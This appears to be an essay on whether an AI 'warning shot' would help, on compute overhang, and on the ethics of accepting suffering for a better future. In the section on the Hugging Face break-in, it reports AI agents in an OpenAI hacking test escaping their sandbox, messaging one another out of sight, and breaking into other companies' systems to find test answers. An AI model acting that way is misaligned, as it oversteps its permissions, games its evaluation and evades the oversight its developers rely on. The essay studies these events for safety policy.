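A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to alarm society but not so large that society cannot respond. History gives some support to people who count on one. Americans had plenty of evidence of Soviet progress in rocketry before October 1957, but Congress spent heavily on science teaching only after the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that month. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that some AI security experts thought politicians would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", referring to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. But Sputnik made Americans speed up, so it is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants caution.

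Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks it is callous for people trying to prevent AI disasters to hope for one. She also expects most such disasters to leave people confused. In her example, an AI that controls intensive-care machines decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients died, and it kills several thousand of them. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a software update, and some relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and the next such event will seem less shocking.

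Elmore argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean and what to do about it. ChatGPT worked as a warning for her because she had thought for years about what it would imply if a computer could hold a conversation. When one did, she left her job in another field to campaign for a pause.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, makes a related objection. A warning shot can make people more afraid but can't make them understand the problem, and frightened people make rushed decisions that may be hard to undo. The places that are already most careful may adopt strict rules first, which would put reckless developers ahead. Governments may also conclude that AI is powerful and that they need more of it.

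In 2023, Bensinger estimated the effect of a hypothetical warning shot, by which he meant an event at least a tenth as deadly and shocking as the attacks of 11 September 2001. He gave it an 85 per cent chance of having no major effect, a 12 per cent chance of making the situation a lot worse and a 3 per cent chance of making it a lot better. He called the figures very unreliable.

They also support his conclusion less than they seem to. In the same example he gave humanity only a 1 per cent chance of a good outcome without a warning shot, so "a lot worse" could lower that chance by at most one percentage point. If "a lot better" meant raising it from 1 per cent to more than 5, the expected effect would be positive. Bensinger accepts that people in a desperate enough position may have to gamble. His objection is stronger for someone who thinks the present course has a fair chance of going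 well.

In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI behind a small disaster will be a fairly weak one, so people may learn a lesson about weak AI. If a terrorist used AI to design a plague, companies might say that they had to quickly build a better AI for fighting plagues. They compare this with COVID-19. Scientists still dispute whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but the possibility did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus experiments worldwide. A severe disaster could be an even worse warning, because governments coping with millions of sick people would have little time to write AI laws, and the data centres would keep running.

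Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example of a shock that did lead to drastic action. After the attacks of 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. This fits Milton Friedman's point that the response to a crisis depends on the ideas "lying around" when it comes, whether those ideas are good or bad. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The people who had drafted the earlier bills did not need to wish for a spill, and they could try to prevent one while they waited. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend much the same for AI. They want people to act on the existing evidence and have a response ready in case something worse happens.

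### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. Without human instruction, they got around both restrictions, shared what they found and searched other companies' computers for the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part and accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) calls the immediate consequences limited, but adds that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

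OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the break-in as a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It did little harm, and AI was clearly responsible, so it avoided the confusion in Elmore's hospital story. Even so, the people closest to it didn't recognize its significance at first. In late May, an internal team had seen agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity crashed an internal service in early July, a different team repaired it without knowing why those messages mattered, and testing resumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood even the break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims or uses methods that its developers did not intend.

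But the incident achieved more than earlier warnings had. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could be released on time.

After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and moved staff to safety and security work. It also began to require automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. OpenAI attributes its stronger safeguards partly to the incident and partly to the abilities of Astra, a model it was about to release, so it would probably have adopted some of them anyway. This is still the best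 evidence for the hope, because an incident that hurt nobody changed the company's behaviour after emails from its own employees had failed to.

### How much did the break-in change?

The independent investigation would not have happened without the incident. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. They could build on earlier cooperation. AI companies had already given METR access to their most capable internal models, as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. According to The Decoder, METR now wants investigators of future incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete records and interview staff.

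In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links the promise to the alarm that followed the attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes it as a response to a similar pledge by Anthropic, a rival company, and both accounts are probably right.

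OpenAI delivered something narrower in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

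The idea behind the scheme is older than the incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites several earlier arguments that outsiders who test only a finished model will miss dangers that arise inside the company. The break-in illustrates this well because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible.

California's lawsuit is the response most attributable to the break-in. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, surrender related profits and pay $2,500 for each proven violation.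 In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found. Bonta is relying on existing laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so he did not have to wait for a new AI law.

The break-in deserves less credit for the White House Accord, which six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

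The administration had started to change its approach in April. Kahn and Forlini write that the hacking ability of Mythos, an Anthropic model, alarmed national security officials. In June the president invited companies to submit their models for government testing before release. Before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, the White House was also reviewing a plan for a self-regulating industry body. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told them that the incident might not bring regulation on its own but added to several other alarms. His description seems fairer than calling the incident a wake-up call or saying it was ignored.

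Some people took the opposite lesson from the attack. Hugging Face had analysed it with a Chinese open model, which anyone can download and run, because the leading American models kept refusing to examine hostile code. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders need open models without restrictions. Within a week Nvidia was leading dozens of companies in an alliance to build open-source security tools, and many of the same companies had urged the government not to ban open models (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). Altman spent part of that week in Washington pushing for the rapid rollout of a model that had taken part in the attack (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*).

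Delangue has a point, since a defence tool that refuses to analyse an attack is not much use. But many safety researchers particularly fear open models, because users can sometimes remove the safeguards. As Bensinger predicted, a frightening incident persuaded some people that the world needed more AI, and specifically open models, which are harder to control.

In the four months after the break-in, people mostly acted through existing organisations, laws and proposals. This supports preparing plans and weakens the case for wanting a bigger shock. A disaster that killed thousands would put governments under far more pressure, but it would not give them better plans than the ones already written.

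### If failure is certain

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue for the advantage of an early failure without assuming that anybody would learn from it. The three philosophers imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so whoever hands it to her may be turning a few broken bones into a death. They think work on AI safety may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

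1. AI will fail at some point, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Suppose that without safety work AI fails in five years and kills 100,000 people, and that with it AI fails in 15 years and kills 10 million. The safety work then leads to 9.9 million more deaths. It can increase expected deaths even if it will probably prevent the later failure. If it has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 10 million, or 500,000, which is still five times the early toll. The chance would have to be 99 per cent for expected deaths to equal the early toll.

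The example leaves out what happens after the early failure. A climber who breaks her ankle at four feet goes home. AI companies might carry on, and then the later failure could happen as well. Let D₁ be the deaths in the early disaster and D₂ the deaths in the later one. Let f be the chance of the later disaster if people do the safety work from the start, and h its chance if they don't and the early disaster happens. The early disaster is better only if:

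D₁ + hD₂ < fD₂, so f − h > D₁/D₂

With the figures above, D₁/D₂ is 0.01, so an early disaster saves lives overall only if it makes the later one more than one percentage point less likely than safety work would. If the later disaster is certain whatever safety researchers do, f is 1, and even a 2 per cent chance of avoiding it would be enough. But if safety work could cut f to 0.3, an early disaster would have to bring h below 0.29. The argument then depends on the same hope as the warning-shot argument, that people who had neglected safety would learn enough from a catastrophe, and Elmore's and Bensinger's objections apply to it too.

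### Is failure certain?

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. The optimist says that safety can improve faster than AI becomes dangerous, but Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to this. Every safety measure depends on people, rules and equipment that sometimes fail. Safety is also harder to achieve than destruction because it needs precision, just as hitting the bullseye is much harder than hitting the wall. And even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes be ahead, and the later this happened, the worse the results would be.

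These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they do not make failure certain. That depends on how quickly people can reduce the risk. If the risk of failure stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one failure in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent over longer periods. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the chance that AI ever fails stays below 2 per cent.

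Air travel has been closer to the second pattern. Far more people fly than in the 1970s, but far fewer die in crashes each year, although pilots and mechanics are as fallible as ever. Cappelen and colleagues set aviation aside, partly because aircraft checklists don't obviously make aircraft more dangerous. That is a fair distinction, but aviation still counts against the claim that human fallibility keeps safety low.

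Aviation may still be too hopeful a comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares note that investigators can work out why an aircraft crashed, while AI companies usually retrain a misbehaving model without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. OpenAI's experience in July gives some support to each side. Its researchers later found that the agents could become over a hundred times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when run with the instructions and software the company uses for its customers. Because the company already had these tools, the result suggests that the risk can fall quickly. But it is much weaker evidence about more capable agents, which may find ways around those tools.

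People who favour mitigation accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage, like someone who puts a net under a cliff. Cappelen and colleagues think this approach faces the same three obstacles, and that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. But they concede that some measures could both make failure less likely and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would make a climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did, so she might get higher and still be hurt less.

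Much practical work on AI safety can stop some failures altogether and cut others short. For example, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Where safety measures both prevent and shorten failures, a more powerful AI won't necessarily cause a worse failure, so the second premise may be false.

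The holist objects to counting only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the objection with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. A person who can save only the village should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be the larger one on the town. They reply that AI is different because nobody can be sure the greatest disaster will come, since a superintelligent AI might take no more notice of people than people take of ants.

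The reply is reasonable, since they can consistently think a failure that kills 10,000 people is more likely than one that kills everybody. But it weakens their argument, because the less likely the larger disaster is, the less there is to gain by accepting a smaller one in the hope of avoiding it.

Another holist thinks a more serious first failure would teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. They admit they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks one bad enough fall would end all climbing for good. A third kind of holist expects the benefits of AI to outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a dangerous gamble.

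If all four premises are true, they support stopping AI development much more strongly than they support letting AI fail early. Someone certain that the climber will fall would do better to get her down than to refuse her the chalk. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument.

### Compute overhang

The remaining argument is that a pause in AI development could make later progress more sudden. A compute overhang exists when developers could use far more computing power than they do, so AI could improve suddenly once they use it. Suppose the computing power a company can afford doubles every year. If the company trains a larger model each year, people have a year to find the faults in each one before a model with twice the computing power arrives. If every company stops training for three years, the next model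 can use eight times as much computing power as the last. A fault that might have shown up harmlessly in a small model could first appear in a very capable one.

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published in February 2023, Altman wrote that one reason to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) fairly soon was that an earlier arrival would probably mean "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". AGI is an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

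The argument depends on the supply of chips growing at the same rate whatever AI developers do. But the success of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy them. Nvidia's sales to data centres rose from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115 billion two years later. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Building AI sooner used up spare computing power, but it also gave investors a reason to pay for much more.

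People now raise the overhang mainly as an objection to pausing. A short pause would create only a small one. If affordable computing power doubles every year, a three-month pause lets the next model use about 19 per cent more computing power. A pause of several years would be a bigger problem unless governments also limited chip production.

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, then a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for overhangs in other technologies and reported finding none. This is useful evidence against treating a jump as inevitable, but few other technologies depend on one input that improves as fast as chips do.

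AI may already have made one sudden advance when researchers began using hardware that already existed. In 2012 researchers in Toronto trained an image-recognition program called AlexNet on two graphics chips made for video games. It misclassified about 15 per cent of the pictures in a well-known contest, compared with 26 per cent for its nearest rival. Gamers had been paying for better chips for years before most AI researchers saw how useful the chips could be. Today's developers use nearly every advanced chip they can get, so a similar jump is less likely unless something stops them for a long time.

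### When is time most valuable?

Paul Christiano, who formerly led AI alignment research at OpenAI, made a more careful version of the argument in early 2023. He suggested that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous systems forward by only half a year, because building chip factories and training researchers takes time. Society would lose a year now but get half a year back later. He thought the later time was worth more, since researchers can study dangers better in systems that show them, and governments take a risk more seriously when it is close.

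If b is the number of years that come back later for each year lost now, and v is the value of a later year compared with a present one, faster progress breaks even when:

bv = 1

With b at 0.5, speeding up breaks even when a later year is worth twice as much as a present one. It gains the equivalent of half a present year if a later year is worth three times as much, and loses half a present year if the two are worth the same.

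In a reply to Christiano, AI Impacts questioned whether any time comes back. Its researchers had done preliminary work on advances in AI and other technologies, and found no sign that a large advance slowed the progress that followed. If that is right, b is close to zero, and speeding up only uses up time. But AI Impacts acknowledged that the dataset was small and probably incomplete, so Christiano's half-year could still be correct.

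The value of v also changes. When dangerous AI is decades away, a later year may be worth many present ones. As the danger gets closer, v falls towards 1 because present years become more valuable. Christiano thought faster progress had probably become harmful around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, though he said he might change his mind. By November 2026, NPR was reporting that researchers were concerned about how close companies had come to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help. If they are close, the same reasoning that used to support speeding up would support slowing down.

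The July break-in fits Christiano's view of when time is most useful. In 2015, no one could have studied how hundreds of capable agents collude, because none existed. But OpenAI worked out what had happened while its largest planned training run was on hold, and faster progress would have left less time for that investigation.

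## Is it wrong to accept suffering as a means to a better future?

Arguments for an early collapse, or an early AI disaster, weigh the people who would suffer now against those who would suffer later. Many philosophers think that even if an early collapse reduced total suffering, that would not settle whether it was right, because nobody has the right to sacrifice other people's lives for a future they may never see. The best-known image of this objection comes from *From the Other Shore*, the Russian writer Alexander Herzen's book of dialogues and essays about the failed revolutions of 1848.

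One of Herzen's speakers asks whether people alive today should be "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". Caryatids are the carved women who hold up the roofs of some Greek temples. The argument is that if it is right to sacrifice this generation for the next, it is also right to sacrifice the next for the one after, so no generation ever benefits. In a 1979 essay on Herzen for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin quotes Herzen's alternative, a nearer goal such as "the laborer's daily wage, or pleasure in the work performed".

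This argument works well against goals that keep receding, such as Nick Land's, since the process he describes has no purpose beyond its own growth. It works less well against a sacrifice with an end date, such as parents going without holidays for ten years to pay for a child's training.

Berlin presented Herzen as a hero of moderation, but the blog essay *The Invisible Future* (2025) objects that the speaker who makes the caryatids argument goes on to accept a cataclysm in which "the innocent and the guilty will perish side by side". The speaker reasons that because each generation has its own worth, its loss needs no justification from what comes next. Togawa, in *ゲルツェンの『向う岸から』について* ("On Herzen's *From the Other Shore*"), warns against identifying any of the speakers with Herzen. The caryatids argument, though good, is therefore poor evidence of what Herzen believed. Even Berlin calls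 Herzen a revolutionary, ready for violent change when the reason was actual misery rather than an abstract principle.

### Repairs and blueprints

Karl Popper, an Austrian refugee from Nazism, turned the objection into a theory of reform in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He opposed "utopian engineering", which rebuilds a whole society to a blueprint, and defended "piecemeal engineering", which changes one institution at a time. His main reason was that people make mistakes. If a new unemployment insurance scheme goes wrong, officials can see roughly why and fix it. But if a government changes property, courts, schools and money in the same year and the shops run out of bread, nobody can tell which change to reverse.

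A blueprint also takes decades to carry out, so planners are tempted to silence anyone who complains along the way, even though those complaints are the best evidence that the plan is failing. China Heritage's *Erewhon & Its Enemies* describes Popper's alternative as continual, often minor adjustments, made "always in response to what people wanted". By this standard a general collapse is worse than a utopian plan, because it changes everything at once without a plan.

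Popper thought the impatience that tempts people to accept suffering for a better future was admirable as well as dangerous. In a later preface, quoted in Bailly's *Karl Popper's The Open Society and its Enemies, Chapters 1-3*, he traced "our greatest troubles" to it. Critics object that problems such as climate change are too big for small repairs, but "piecemeal" reforms need not be small. Popper's examples included health insurance and educational reform, which affect millions of people and which a later government can still correct.

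Popper also thought governments should try to reduce suffering instead of maximising happiness, a view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* discusses as negative utilitarianism. People agree much more easily about hunger than about the ideal life. But the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that a ruler who cared only about ending suffering should kill everyone painlessly. Popper's rule therefore needs a second rule, that a ruler has no right to end other people's lives.

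In a short statement written in 1994 and published twenty years later, Berlin (2014) blamed the twentieth century's mass murders on the belief that a perfect society is within reach. Any sacrifice seems justified to someone who believes this. In the expected-value test for collapse, the belief makes the gain infinite, so even a tiny chance of success outweighs any number of deaths. Berlin argued that perfection is impossible even in theory, because good things conflict. Complete liberty lets the strong prey on the weak, while complete equality requires holding some people back. If he is right, the gain is finite, and a tiny chance of success no longer outweighs any number of deaths.

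Berlin probably blamed ideas too much, since fear and love of power must explain much of what Stalin did. But his argument against infinite gains does not depend on his account of history.

### Trotsky's defence and Dewey's reply

Leon Trotsky, who had built the Red Army, wrote *Their Morals and Ours* in 1938 to answer critics who thought him no better than Stalin. He argued that almost everybody accepts terrible means for a good enough end. Civil war with modern weapons inevitably kills old people and children, he wrote, yet supporters of the Spanish Republic preferred it to fascist slavery. Anyone who wanted Franco beaten had to accept "civil war with its wake of horrors and crimes". Only a strict pacifist can reject this argument and still hold that causing innocent deaths is always wrong.

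Trotsky did not think the end justified every means. In a passage that Workers Vanguard reprinted as *On Revolutionary Morality* (2006), he says the end needs justifying too, and that it must increase humanity's power over nature and abolish the power of one person over another. He rules out means that turn workers against each other, or that try "to make the masses happy without their participation". The same objection applies to a plan to make them miserable without their participation. But Trotsky's respect for participation had limits. A year after writing the passage, he defended a party that uses the state against dangers from "the backward layers of the proletariat itself".

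The American philosopher John Dewey headed the commission that cleared Trotsky of the charges made at the Moscow trials (Novack, 1965). In *John Dewey on Their Morals and Ours*, Dewey (1938) agreed with Trotsky that only consequences can justify a means, and he was willing to accept Trotsky's goal. But he objected that "end" can mean either what a person aims at or what actually results, and that only the results can justify a means, however sincere the aim. Results depend on the means, so a person has to compare the available means and find out where each one leads.

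Trotsky skipped this step and deduced class struggle from what he took to be the law of history. Dewey wrote that this was like a doctor deducing the only route to health from a law of biology and seeing no need to investigate further. There are also many ways to conduct a class struggle, and no law of history can show which of them frees anybody. New Politics agrees that Dewey objected mainly to this deduction, not to the principle that ends justify means. Trotsky meant to answer but never found the time.

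Trotsky's defence of hostage-taking shows why the objection matters. In 1919 he issued a decree making army commanders' relatives hostages, to deter the commanders from treason. He wrote later that it had led to hardly a single execution, and that greater severity from the start would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. He offered no evidence for this claim about consequences. The German Communists made the same mistake in 1933, when they deduced that Hitler's dictatorship would hasten the revolution. More recently, Guillaume Verdon has deduced a programme from a law he calls the "will of the universe".

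### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Dewey and Trotsky both judged actions by their results. Thinkers in an older tradition, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, also consider what part the harm plays in the plan. Philosophers often explain this with the example of two bomber pilots. One destroys a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will kill children in the school next door. The other bombs a school so that the parents will lose heart and their government will surrender. The same number of children die in each case. If the children were away that day, the plan to destroy the factory would still work, but the plan to terrorise the parents would fail because it depended on killing the children.

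The same test separates two kinds of accelerationist. Someone who wants wages to fall so that workers will revolt is using the workers as tools, because the plan depends on their misery and fails if wages rise. An engineer who automates a warehouse may expect 300 people to lose their jobs, but is not using them as tools, because the warehouse would run just as well if they all found better jobs the next morning.

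Automating the warehouse may still be wrong. People who defend the distinction also require that the benefit be large enough to justify the side effects, and that whoever causes the harm take reasonable steps to reduce it. A company that could retrain its workers cheaply but doesn't has wronged them, even though it didn't need them to suffer.

Some cases are harder to judge. Marx backed free trade to hasten the revolution but expected workers to be just as poor under tariffs, so he was counting on misery that he did not believe he was increasing. A person who hopes for an AI disaster as a warning needs victims for the hope to come true, but does not cause the disaster by hoping for it. A person who weakens a safeguard to bring the disaster about is using people. Theodore Kaczynski clearly used people, because he wrote in his manifesto that he had killed to get his message noticed.

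Trotsky (1939), in *Moralists and Sycophants Against Marxism*, thought the distinction was cowardly. He argued that a shell may land on friends, enemies or their children, whereas whoever takes hostages can at least choose people with ties to the other side. He mocked his critics by drafting a moral code for civil war that first bans hostages, then the bombing of cities, then artillery, and finally bayonets.

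Trotsky was right that side effects can be far larger than deliberate harm, and generals have often used the term as an excuse. But his joke is weaker than it looks, because people can write and follow rules that allow some harsh methods and forbid others, even though soldiers break them. In 1949 the Geneva Conventions banned hostage-taking in civil wars and left artillery legal. Abraham Lincoln, whom Trotsky admired for not shrinking from the most severe means, issued a code in 1863 that allowed his army harsh measures but forbade torture and poison.

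### Who chooses and who pays

People are free to accept suffering for the sake of their own future. Workers who vote to strike give up their wages, share the hardship, expect to gain if they win, and can return to work if they lose. Much of the risk in the unarmed campaigns that Erica Chenoweth studied also fell on people who had chosen to join. A general collapse would first harm people who need insulin, dialysis or food aid, and children, who can't consent to it.

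In *From the Other Shore*, Herzen defends setting out for socialism without knowing what it would be like. He says that Columbus would never have set sail if he had insisted on knowing where he was going. *The Invisible Future* replies that people who can't describe their destination can't tell whether they are getting closer to it. Columbus is also an unfortunate example because the people who suffered most from his voyage, the Taíno of Hispaniola, had no say in it. His sailors were paid for the risk they took, while most of the Taíno were dead within about fifty years.

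Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because any of the lobbies Mancur Olson described could then veto reform. Elections are a workable substitute, because the losers keep their rights and can try to reverse the decision.

Compensation can also make a change fairer. Suppose a new machine earns a company $10 million and costs its workers $3 million in lost pay. The company could repay the workers in full and still be $7 million ahead. Whether it does so usually depends on a union, a court or a tax office. These institutions do not always compensate the right people. When Britain abolished slavery in its colonies, it compensated the owners but not the slaves. After a collapse, there would be nobody to make the winners pay.

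### The charge of antihumanism

In *Prometheus and Gaia* (2022), the philosophers Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim argue that accelerationists start from a mistaken assumption, which they share with the ecological pessimists who want to restrain technology. Both treat the human being as a burden or "drag" on something superior, AI for one side and the Earth for the other. Anthem Press, the book's publisher, describes both as subordinating "human welfare and reason" to an alien "other". Noys calls the book's criticism devastating. He finds the same irrationalism in the left-accelerationists as in Land, and attributes it to the taste for will and myth that both inherited from Nietzsche.

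The charge fits Land, who calls mankind the temporary host of capitalism. It also fits some of what Verdon says, since he has described suffering as not objective. It fits Srnicek and Williams poorly, because they want people to work less and live better.

The best answer to Fluss and Frim comes from James Trafford and Pete Wolfendale, who call their position rationalist inhumanism. They want to keep what they see as the core of humanism, the ability to reason, and drop the assumption that only humans have it. Someone can deny that human nature is fixed and still believe that people matter. For example, someone who expects our descendants to replace their failing organs with machines can still object to hurting anyone now. But if the ability to reason is what counts, it is unclear what protects a baby or an old man with dementia. Anyone who holds this view needs to add that pain matters in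 itself, which is consistent with accelerationism.

### Acting on a guess

Berlin's summary of Herzen includes a simpler argument about knowledge. We know that thousands will die today, but not whether millions will ever enjoy the promised happiness. If distant effects are as likely to be good as bad, they cancel out in the expected total, and the decision depends on the immediate harm.

But distant effects do not always cancel out. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes between cases where we have no reason to expect one long-run effect rather than its opposite and cases where we have many reasons on each side but no way to weigh them. Collapse is a case of the second kind, as is any large reform. Taken far enough, the argument from ignorance therefore counts against doing anything. It is a weaker objection to Popper's reformers, who can see what happened after one step before they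 take another.

Ignorance is more dangerous when many people are free to act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people could each release a dangerous virus, and each would do so only if they honestly estimated that the shock would do the world good. If one person is enough to release it, the most optimistic member of the group decides for everyone.

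The chance of a mistake rises quickly with the size of the group. Let the true value of the act be −1, and let each person's estimate miss the truth by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the act worthwhile. With n people judging independently:

P(someone acts) = 1 − 0.84ⁿ

In this example, the chance that at least one person wrongly goes ahead is 58 per cent for a group of five and 97 per cent for a group of twenty, even though nobody is reckless or ill-meaning. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position talk to one another, vote, or treat the others' restraint as evidence against their own judgment. The problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse, can also stop good projects, because the most pessimistic member decides when any one member can block a project.

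Other people's restraint is poor evidence against acting if they profit from the way things are. An abolitionist could learn nothing from a slave-owner's belief that slavery should continue, but had more reason to heed other abolitionists. In 1859 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, refused to join John Brown's raid on the federal arsenal at Harpers Ferry and warned him that he was walking into a trap. Brown went ahead with 21 men. No slave uprising followed, and Virginia hanged him. But the raid also frightened the South and pushed it towards secession, so it may have brought the end of slavery closer in a way neither man could have predicted.

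### When the present order does the harm

The objections so far have all concerned the harm that upheaval does, but the people who suffer under the existing order did not consent to it either, and waiting prolongs their suffering. Mark Twain wrote in 1889 that France had had two Reigns of Terror, one lasting months and the other a thousand years, and that people shuddered only at the short one. Herzen admitted that the old order "was good only to us", the educated few, and asked what the hungry would have to mourn at its funeral. Popper himself accepted violent revolution against a tyranny that left no other way out, provided that the revolution's only aim was democracy.

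The revolt against slavery in the French colony of Saint-Domingue is about as strong a case as history offers for accepting suffering as a means to a better future. Roughly half a million enslaved people grew sugar and coffee there in 1791, and about half of those newly arrived from Africa died within a few years. The enslaved people rose up that August and forced France to abolish slavery in the colony by 1794. When Napoleon sent an army in 1802, partly to restore slavery, they defeated it, and in 1804 they founded Haiti. Perhaps 200,000 of the colony's people died, along with tens of thousands of European soldiers.

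Afterwards, Haiti's early rulers forced many former slaves back to work on plantations, and in 1825 France sent warships to demand 150 million francs for its lost property. But slavery never returned. It is hard to see what peaceful route the slaves could have taken, since they had no vote and the planters would not give them up. That does not excuse the killings of 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines, the new ruler, ordered the deaths of most of the remaining French inhabitants, including women and children who threatened nobody.

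The American Civil War killed about 700,000 soldiers and freed nearly 4 million people. If each of the dead lost 40 years of life, the war took 28 million years of life. Each year of slavery took about 4 million years of freedom. If a year in slavery is as bad as a year lost to death, the war prevented more harm than it caused if it ended slavery more than seven years early. If a year in slavery is only a third as bad, the war had to end slavery more than 21 years early. Brazil abolished slavery without a civil war in 1888, 23 years after the United States. If American slavery would otherwise have lasted as long, the war was justified even on the lower valuation, though not by much. An independent Confederacy might have kept slavery for far longer. Lincoln had also tried to end slavery peacefully in the slave states that had stayed in the Union. In 1862 he offered them federal money to free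 their slaves gradually, but they refused.

The burden of the American Civil War was not fairly shared. A drafted northerner could at first avoid service by paying $300, which a labourer might need most of a year to earn. But about 180,000 black men, many of them former slaves, served in the Union army.

Neither war depended on making the victims more miserable. If the planters had freed everyone on the first day, the rebels in Saint-Domingue would have had what they wanted, but the same act would have defeated a plan that relied on misery to cause revolt. The slaves also had a definite goal that would benefit them and not just their distant descendants, so it met Herzen's demand that the goal be close at hand. And they did not need to guess what would follow a general breakdown, because ending slavery was itself most of the improvement.

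After slavery ended, someone still had to prevent its return. In Saint-Domingue, this was a disciplined army built largely by Toussaint Louverture, a former slave. In the American South, it was the federal government, whose Congress, courts and army had survived the war. Black men in the South voted and won seats in Congress while federal troops were there to protect them. The government withdrew that protection in 1877, and over the next three decades white southerners used violence and new laws to take the vote from most of them.

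## Does the case for faster AI depend on accepting harm?

Accelerationists point out that slowing AI down harms people too. Andreessen writes in his manifesto that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that allowing deaths it could have prevented is "a form of murder". TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death he expects AI to reduce.

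Murder is the wrong word for delaying a treatment. A cancer researcher who takes a year off may do that, and nobody calls it murder. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives AI might end. The first question now has an answer, since Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, which would surely delay some medicine.

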